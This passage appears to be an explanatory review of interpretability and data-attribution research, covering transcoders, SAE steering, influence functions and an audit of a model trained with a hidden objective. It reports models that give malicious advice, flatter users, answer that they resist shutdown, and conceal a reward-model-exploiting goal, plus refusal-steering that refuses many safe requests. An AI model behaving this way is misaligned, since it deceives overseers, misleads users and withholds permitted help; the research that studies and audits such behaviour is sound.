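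The transcoder reproduced the network's activations for all 16 possible inputs, but when training pushed it hard enough to use few latents, none were active in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. A reader of the resulting graph would conclude that the network needs only one step, but the real network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Ordinary transcoders, trained with one dictionary per layer, did recover the second step.

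Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training penalty. The penalty on a latent depends on the length of all its output weights joined into one vector. A latent that writes to four layers with a weight vector of length 1 in each has a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate latents that each write to one of those layers would have a total length of 4. Training therefore favours early latents that write directly to many later layers, even where the model computes something in between.

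Their evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows the true mechanism. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the top answer came from latents in the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but the contributions were spread about evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders.

The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a passage from the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were also active on a licence the researchers had made up, and steering them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, which made the answer look purely memorised. They call this evidence suggestive, because the extra step might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

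The success of the state swaps doesn't answer this objection. The swaps show that labelled latents control the answer as expected, whereas Lange and colleagues ask whether the graph leaves out steps, so both results can be right. For the Dallas prompt, the Texas step is more credible because the transcoder found it despite a bias towards skipping it. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since a collapsed two-step computation could produce the same connection. A graph with no intermediate step is weak evidence that the model memorised the answer.

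### Editing a fact and comparing the graphs

The Dallas experiment needed a person to find the latents for Texas. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) instead find the latents for a fact by editing the fact and comparing the model's graphs before and after. They use MEMIT to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, then build one graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both. The latents that disappear after the edit should relate to Paris, and the new ones to Rome.

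Simply comparing activations before and after an edit picks out too many latents to be useful. Over 500 edits, an average of 96.2% of the latents in the edited graph had become more active. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much latent activations changed on prompts about neighbouring facts, which the edit should not affect, and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of those changes. With this cut-off, 14.0% of the latents in the edited graph counted as more active, and 3.2% of those in the original graph counted as less active.

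The latents that appeared after the Eiffel Tower edit included ones for Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and the popes. Those that disappeared included ones for the Louvre and the French Revolution. One latent on the list probably reflects the act of editing rather than the fact, because it turned up in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, in the layers that MEMIT changes.

To test the lists on 24 CounterFact edits, Friedman and Song patched new values for the top 5% of latents into the unedited model all at once. They compared this with patching the same number of latents chosen by their influence on the answer. The table shows the change in the answer's score relative to the average score of all tokens.

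| Test | Circuit-Diff | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no cut-off | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with cut-off | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no cut-off | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with cut-off | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Both methods did much better than choosing latents at random. Patching one latent at a time rarely had much effect. Friedman and Song attribute this to each concept being split over several latents.

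Circuit-Diff had a clear advantage only in raising the new answer, and MEMIT had created the route to that answer. In the Eiffel Tower case, many of the new latents were at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT edits. An edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, so these latents may show how the edit works without showing where the model originally stored "Paris". The latents that disappeared are better evidence about the original fact, but ranking the latents in the original graph by influence found some that were at least about as effective, without needing an edit.

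The edit also makes the second graph less reliable, because the transcoder learned to imitate the unedited model. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to answer that passes through latents and not through error terms. It fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. For the Eiffel Tower it was 0.49 after the edit, so about half of the influence on the answer "Rome" passed through error terms, which nobody can interpret. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the score.

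## Finding and steering the causes of misaligned answers

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Some faults, such as a tendency to recommend crimes, appear only across many prompts, so finding their cause means combining attributions from many answers. Researchers at OpenAI did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give bad answers on one narrow subject starts giving malicious answers on others. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write insecure code.

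In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o suggests freelance work and selling valuables when asked for ten ways to get money quickly. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it instead suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

### Comparing the model before and after training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first looked for the cause of misaligned answers without using attribution. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and ranked the latents by how much their activity rose after the model was trained on bad advice. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

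The strongest of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character before any of this training. Strengthening a villain character makes bad car advice more likely, which the training rewards, but it also makes the villain's other behavior more likely.

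Monitoring this latent could give an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the usual test still found no misaligned answers.

However, a latent can become more active without causing the misaligned behaviour, and one that does cause it may not rank in the top 1,000. The method also needs a second, well-behaved model for comparison. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore chose latents by attribution, which needs only the misaligned model.

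### Deriving the attribution score

Let $a_t$ be the activation at a middle layer for token $t$ of the prompt, and let $d_i$ be the unit vector in the direction of latent $i$. The projection $p = a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Let $L$ be the log-loss of a completion $C$, defined as the negative log of the probability the model assigns to $C$.

Mean ablation replaces $p$ with $\bar{p} = \bar{a} \cdot d_i$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. If the latent made $C$ more likely, the loss goes up:

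$$\Delta L = L(\bar{p}) - L(p)$$

Computing this exactly would take a separate run for each of about two million latents. A first-order Taylor expansion around the actual value $p$ gives

$$L(\bar{p}) \approx L(p) + L'(p)\,(\bar{p} - p)$$

By the chain rule, $L'(p) = g_t \cdot d_i$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. Substituting this gives the attribution score:

$$\Delta L \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

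This is gradient times input with the average as the baseline. The minus sign gives a positive score to a latent that lowers the loss. The first factor measures how sensitive the completion is to the latent's direction, and the second measures how far the activation departs from its average along that direction, so a high score requires both. An unusually low projection can also produce a positive score if an average projection would have made $C$ less likely.

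The formula uses the SAE's directions but skips its encoder, the part that determines which latents are active. Where two directions overlap, activity in one therefore also counts towards the other's score.

For example, suppose the model gives the completion a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-p})$, and the average projection is 0. If $p = 1$, ablation lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693, an increase of 0.380. The gradient at $p = 1$ is −0.269, so the attribution score is $-(-0.269)(1 - 0) = 0.269$, which underestimates the increase in loss but is accurate enough for making a shortlist.

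Now let $p = 5$. The probability falls from 0.993 to 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.686. But the curve is almost flat at $p = 5$, where the gradient is only −0.0067, so the score is 0.033, about a twentieth of the true effect. A latent that makes the answer nearly certain can therefore score lower than one that makes it only somewhat more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as a remedy but use the simpler formula.

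### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

The score for a single completion reflects the fault but also everything else about the answer, such as its language and topic. To isolate the fault, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used prompts that the misaligned model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. They paired a bad completion $C$ with a good completion $C'$ of the same prompt, subtracted the attribution for $C'$ from the attribution for $C$, and averaged the differences over tokens and pairs.

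The activations on the prompt are the same for both completions, because a language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. For one pair, the difference therefore simplifies to

$$\Delta_i = -\,\text{mean}_t\Big[\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)\Big]$$

This method ranks latents by how much their activity on the prompt favours the bad answer over the good one. It misses latents that become active only partway through the answer. It also doesn't explain why the model gave the bad answer one time and the good one another, because the difference came from random sampling.

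The researchers then steered with each of the 100 latents that had the largest differences. They subtracted the latent's direction in the misaligned model to see whether the fault became rarer, and added it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the fault appeared. GPT-5 graded the new answers. For comparison, the researchers repeated these tests with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models.

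### False health advice and misplaced validation

In the first case, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. Attribution over 35 pairs of completions produced a list of latents, many of them recognisably related to misalignment. The words closest to their directions included "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". In the second case, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers ran attribution over 148 pairs for this case.

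In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the fault, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this unsurprising, since attribution, unlike a difference in activity, estimates causal effects. They expect the gap to widen after broader training, which would change the activity of many latents for reasons unrelated to the fault.

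Both faults were already known, and a grader could recognise them. Attribution removes the need for a second model when choosing latents. But someone still has to supply examples of the bad behaviour, so an auditor looking for a fault nobody has noticed would have no pairs to start from.

### The "provocative" latent

The same latent had the highest attribution difference in both cases. It is most active on political argument and emotional public commentary, and its direction is close to words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The researchers named it "provocative". It was also the strongest of all the latents they tested for steering towards either fault, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the comparison model in the first case had no misaligned behaviour to begin with.

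The increases show that steering in this direction is enough to produce either fault. They are unlikely to be flukes of testing many latents, because attribution had already ranked this one first. But they don't show that the latent accounts for 53% of the misalignment in the model trained on health advice. The figures depend on the steering strength, and they measure the effect of adding the direction, not of removing it from the misaligned model. A better measure would be how much the fault shrinks in that model when the latent's projection is set to its average.

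The figures also do not show that the two faults have a common cause. Violent rhetoric is likely to count as misaligned, and an impassioned reply that agrees with a user's grievance may count as undesirable validation, so a latent for heated language could raise both scores even if the two models went wrong for different reasons.

### Latents that protect against misalignment

Training on bad advice also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most in GPT-4o. Several of the latents that could undo the misalignment relate to answering questions or giving advice.

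The latent whose activity fell the most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent, and it is strongly active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent. The other latents that restored good behaviour made the models less coherent.

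Suppressing the protective latents in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. So an engineer may be able to repair a fault by restoring a latent even if losing that latent would not have caused the fault on its own. The toxic persona latent, by contrast, could both cause misalignment when amplified in the original model and reduce it when suppressed in a misaligned one.

### Why a latent that steers need not be a cause

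A latent can pass a steering test without having contributed to the original answer. The attribution formula multiplies the completion's sensitivity to the latent's direction by the activation's departure from its average along that direction. Steering replaces the second factor with an amount the experimenter chooses. Suppose the gradient of the loss along the direction is −0.5 and the activation's projection is exactly average. The latent's attribution is zero, and mean ablation changes nothing. But adding 4 units of the direction lowers the loss by about 2 if the gradient stays constant, which makes the completion about seven times as likely.

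Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw a similar distinction between gradients, which find latents that could cause a completion, and attribution, which estimates which ones did. Their steering test mostly checks whether a latent could cause the completion. Subtracting the latent's direction in the misaligned model comes closer to checking whether it did, but subtracting too much can take the projection far below its average, which does more than remove the latent's contribution.

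Steering one latent may also affect a model's behaviour through neighbouring latents. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, point out that pushing by $\alpha$ along one direction shifts the activation along another by about $\alpha c$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between them. They measured how hard they had to push each latent to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many close neighbours generally needed a weaker push, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.546 between crowding and the strength required. They suggest that the neighbours help produce the behaviour, which would make it partly due to latents that the experimenter did not mean to steer. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-8B crowding predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

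Changing a model's behaviour with a steering vector does not show which direction the model normally uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models and five traits, geometrically different vectors had indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

The evidence for the provocative latent is stronger than a steering result alone, because its attribution shows that it was either unusually active on the relevant prompts or unusually inactive in a way that favoured the bad answers. Ablating the latent and sampling new answers would test its role more directly.

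### What steering costs

Steering strong enough to change behaviour often damages the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", and that some steered responses were incoherent or broke off. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. But a coherent answer can still be wrong, so the model may lose other abilities even within this limit.

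O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the losses in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the latents that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. They then clamped this latent (held its strength at a fixed value) and compared the results with those from a system prompt telling the model to consider safety. All figures are percentages.

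| Measure | Unchanged | Safety prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe requests refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe requests refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
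| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model refuse many more unsafe requests in Wild Guard than the safety prompt did. But at the higher setting, the model also refused most of the safe requests and answered fewer than half as many mathematics problems correctly. The model never refused a question in the ability tests, so refusals do not explain the drop in correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the latents behind refusal are entangled with general abilities. The safety prompt barely affected ability and worked better against attacks spread over several turns, although it made the model refuse more safe requests in XSTest.

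Engineers may be able to avoid the most damaging latents. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicts side effects from easily computed statistics gathered before any steering. The predictions worked well in three models but only weakly in Gemma-2-2B, and the most useful statistics varied from one model to another. Engineers would still have to validate the predictions on their own models.

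### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison. In this benchmark, a model must follow an instruction while incorporating a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a steered answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

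On average over two Gemma-2 models, prompting scored 0.894 and LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights, scored 0.615. Steering with SAE latents scored 0.165. Steering with the simple difference between average activations with and without the concept scored higher, at 0.239. For every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

Wu and colleagues had picked latents by their published labels, so they also tried choosing the latent that best detected each concept in labelled examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. A latent that reliably detects a concept may do little to make the model write about it.

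Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing latents that detect patterns in the input from latents that influence the output. In their Gemma experiments, one early-layer latent responds to the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". They propose an output score, computed by amplifying a latent on a neutral prompt and measuring how much this promotes the words associated with its direction. The table compares their results for Gemma-2-9B with those from AxBench.

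| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE latents, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but relative to their own unfiltered runs, filtering gives a 1.9-fold improvement at layer 20 and a 1.2-fold improvement at layer 31. Filtering also discards latents that steer poorly, so the higher average does not mean that an engineer can steer towards any concept she needs.

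In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. With the best-matched labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench but remained behind prompting. Removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that poor labels were a large part of the original problem. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed products.

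These comparisons mostly steer with one latent at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some random selections from the top candidates worked better than the group of latents with the highest individual scores. Ranking latents separately by attribution may therefore miss a combination that works well.

For emergent misalignment, a short round of fine-tuning may be a simpler fix. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned (a single ambiguous case). Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, left 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on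 secure code. They caution that so little retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

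## Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Steering and further fine-tuning repair a model after it has learned an unwanted behaviour. Developers can also find the training examples that caused the behaviour, remove them and train again. This would have been easy in the emergent misalignment experiments, because the researchers had put the bad advice in the training data themselves. But developers who discover a fault in a model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples usually don't know which ones caused it.

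### Influence functions

Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $L(z, \theta)$ its loss on example $z$. If example $z_m$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, training on $N$ examples arrives at

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta)$$

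At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m) = 0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for $\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}$ and applying the chain rule to an output $f$ gives the influence of the example:

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m)$$

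The first factor describes how the output responds to changes in the weights, and the last describes how the example pushes on the weights. The inverse Hessian shrinks that push in directions where the rest of the data already tightly constrains the weights. Multiplying the result by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of deleting the example.

If a model is a single number $\theta$, fitted by least squares to the data 2, 4 and 9, training sets $\theta$ to their mean, 5. With a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the Hessian is 1 and the influence of the 9 on $\theta$ is $9 - 5 = 4$, so the formula predicts that deleting the 9 lowers $\theta$ by 4/3. Deleting it actually lowers the mean from 5 to 3, a drop of 2. With a million data points, the estimate would be almost exact because each point would have so little weight.

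For a language model, the obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. With 52 billion weights, it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Older methods avoided writing it out, but needed up to thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, got around this with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block using two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which are easy to work with. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC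 then corrects the scale along each direction separately.

This work is now dated, but it raised the size of the largest model studied with influence functions from 300 million parameters to 52 billion. One test looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's answer that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts only shared short strings of words with the answer. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a departing crew. Influence was usually spread over many texts, and it fell to almost nothing when the related phrases appeared in reverse order. This is consistent with the failure of edited models on reversed questions.

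Even an exact calculation would not reliably predict the result of retraining, because developers stop training before it reaches a minimum and a large network has many equally good minima. Grosse and colleagues explain that under these conditions the formula approximates how the weights would shift if they had to stay close to their present values. Removing examples and retraining is therefore a necessary check on the scores.

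### Scoring data against a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, took a cheaper route. They looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, and the persona vector $v$ is a difference between two average activations, like the steering vectors described earlier. Chen, Arditi and colleagues then used these vectors to score fine-tuning data. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, the score is

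$$s(x, y) = v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

where $y'$ is the answer the model gives before fine-tuning and $a$ is the activation at one layer. Suppose a user gets a date wrong, the training answer agrees with him, and the model would have corrected him. If the training answer reaches 5 units along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer 1, the example scores 4. A model that would have agreed anyway has little to learn from the example, and the score is close to zero.

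Developers can calculate this score before fine-tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the original study found strong correlations between the projections of the training data and the later change in the trait. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has since applied a similar projection to the data from every stage of training to find where sycophancy comes from.

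*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how the score relates to an influence function. The argument starts with the influence of a training example on the activation along $v$ for some test prompt. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores how the other examples constrain the weights. It then makes the same replacement for the matrix that describes how a change learned from the training example carries over to the test prompt. This removes the test prompt and leaves the gradient of the loss along $v$. Finally, it uses the difference between the two answers' activations in place of that gradient, a step that is more of an intuition than a derivation. The result measures whether an example points towards a trait, but it no longer estimates how this model would change if the example were missing.

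Kowal and colleagues tested the difference for two traits, evil and sycophancy, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models in the original study's code. They used four datasets that mixed harmless examples equally with extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed some of them, retrained, and had a language model score the trait from 0 to 100. Persona scores beat ordinary influence functions when the data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did for evil. They were less reliable on the mathematics, where the errors don't resemble malice. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian.

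An even simpler score, $v^\top a(x, y)$, takes 57 seconds because the model doesn't have to generate an answer. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data but did best on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training a Qwen2-7B model on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the safest 5% gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

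### Removing examples and retraining

A removal experiment needs two comparisons. Deleting random examples shows how much any loss of data matters, and deleting examples that merely look similar shows whether attribution finds anything a text search would miss. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes both comparisons and is the most carefully controlled of the recent studies. But it covers only grammar, testing 15 patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "itself", in models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.

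For each pattern, they used influence functions to rank every sentence by its effect on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, and tested the model on sentence pairs they had not used in the ranking. One control removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Another removed the 60,000 sentences that scored highest on BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words.

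Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also reduced accuracy more than removing the BM25 sentences. The effect was specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 for removing another pattern's. Some of the largest losses were on patterns the models had barely learned, where removal may only have changed how the models responded to the test's sentence templates.

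Text search is sometimes competitive with attribution methods. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that replacing the documents found by BM25 also lowered accuracy, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and trails them on others. BM25 is therefore worth trying before computing influence scores.

Xiao and Aranguri provide the best example involving a harmful behaviour. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, refuses a harmful request but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It learned this from 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. They represented each pair by the difference between the two answers' activations, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the harmful change. They then removed the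 top-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, which was 7.6% before any removal.

| Pairs ranked by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Gradient-based influence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Activation direction | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Toxicity, rated by a language model | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

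The random row varies by 1.5 points with no clear pattern, so the gap between 2.9% and 3.6% may be noise. Asking a language model which accepted answers were toxic worked about as well as attribution, and better than the activation direction when only 3,000 pairs were removed. But it cost about $500, compared with $30, and it requires knowing that toxicity is the problem. The researchers first noticed the behaviour by clustering prompts and training pairs by similarity, without specifying a fault in advance.

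Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with a compliant answer marked as better than a refusal. Swapping the labels of 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses to 1.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to about 68%. Swapping random pairs lowered mathematics accuracy just as much, so the loss came from the swapping rather than the choice of pairs.

### When many examples teach the same thing

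Removing the most influential examples works less well when the remaining examples train the same behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the data changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential 20% reduced the figure only to about 40%, averaged over 12 retrained models, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking therefore carried information, but a random 5% of the examples was enough to misalign the model as badly as the full set, so removing a modest share of the data could not have repaired it. As with other redundant inputs, examples that train the same behaviour may each score close to zero, and adding up their scores won't show the effect of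 removing them all.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Preference training raised this from 12% to 32%, although the roughly 260,000 pairs contained no example of the behaviour. They ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, with hardly any effect. A better ranking might work, but training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs still produced the full level of sycophancy, so more than 70% of the data could be removed without reducing it.

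The cause was how developers had built the dataset. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the accepted answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to the user. Training on these pairs alone produced 35% sycophancy, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing answer-writing models that are about equally sycophantic. Reading the highest-scoring examples would not reveal this remedy.

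### Costs and benefits compared with editing weights

Correcting the training data has advantages over editing weights. Developers can do it before the model learns the behaviour, and they can reuse the cleaned data for later models. An edit may also override a fact but leave it recoverable, whereas retraining without the examples that taught the fact leaves nothing to recover, provided that no other examples taught it.

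Retraining takes the most computation. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution, puts a light fine-tuning run on a model with 8 billion parameters at about 24 hours on one A6000 graphics card, which most laboratories can manage. Dai and colleagues had to train 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours even though the models were tiny. Scoring a large model's original training data is also a problem, because computing a gradient for every text takes as much computation as training did. Open-source tools such as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues' *Bergson* (2026) reduce the programming work, but users still need the training data. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model whose developers had released the post-training data and intermediate checkpoints.

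### Evidence about data provenance

A regulator might want such traces to learn where a model's behaviour came from. They are most convincing for whole sources. Xiao and Aranguri knew which of 20 language models had written each accepted answer, and found that a few models were heavily over-represented among the harmful pairs. Removing all data from the four worst, as ranked by a variant of their method, cut harmful responses from 7.6% to 1.2%. A developer could present such a result as evidence that a particular supplier's data caused a fault, and a regulator with access to the data could repeat the test. Traces to single documents are much weaker. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that methods based on shared words, on embeddings and on gradients often pick different examples. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues,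 2026) found in controlled retraining tests that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always show the property in question. Rankings also depend on the model, and for the career advice some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores. A low score also does not show that a document was absent from the training data. A regulator would need the developer's records to establish that.

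## Auditing a language model trained with a hidden objective

Engineers usually know what fault they are tracing to a latent or a training example, but an auditor may first have to discover the fault in a model trained to hide it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers including Samuel Marks, a developer of SHIFT, tests whether this is possible. The researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams that didn't know the objective to find it.

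### Planting the objective

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where people would prefer a different answer. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers made up 52 biases that reward models might have. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whatever the dish.

chrisg777, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a reader's notes on the paper, outlines the training. The model first learned from synthetic documents, such as news articles, that described all 52 biases. The researchers then fine-tuned it on answers that exploited 47 of them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded these exploits and penalised any answer that admitted the objective.

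The researchers left five biases out of the last two stages. The model exploited those too, along with new biases that appeared only in a prompt, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

### What the four teams could use

The three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model remotely through an API, and failed despite what VentureBeat calls extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take a team "a few days". According to chrisg777, only two of the teams could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

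| Team | Weights | Training data | SAEs | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

Team 3's success means that SAEs weren't necessary. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, because every team had both or neither. With only one or two teams per condition, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

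### Conversation, data search and SAEs

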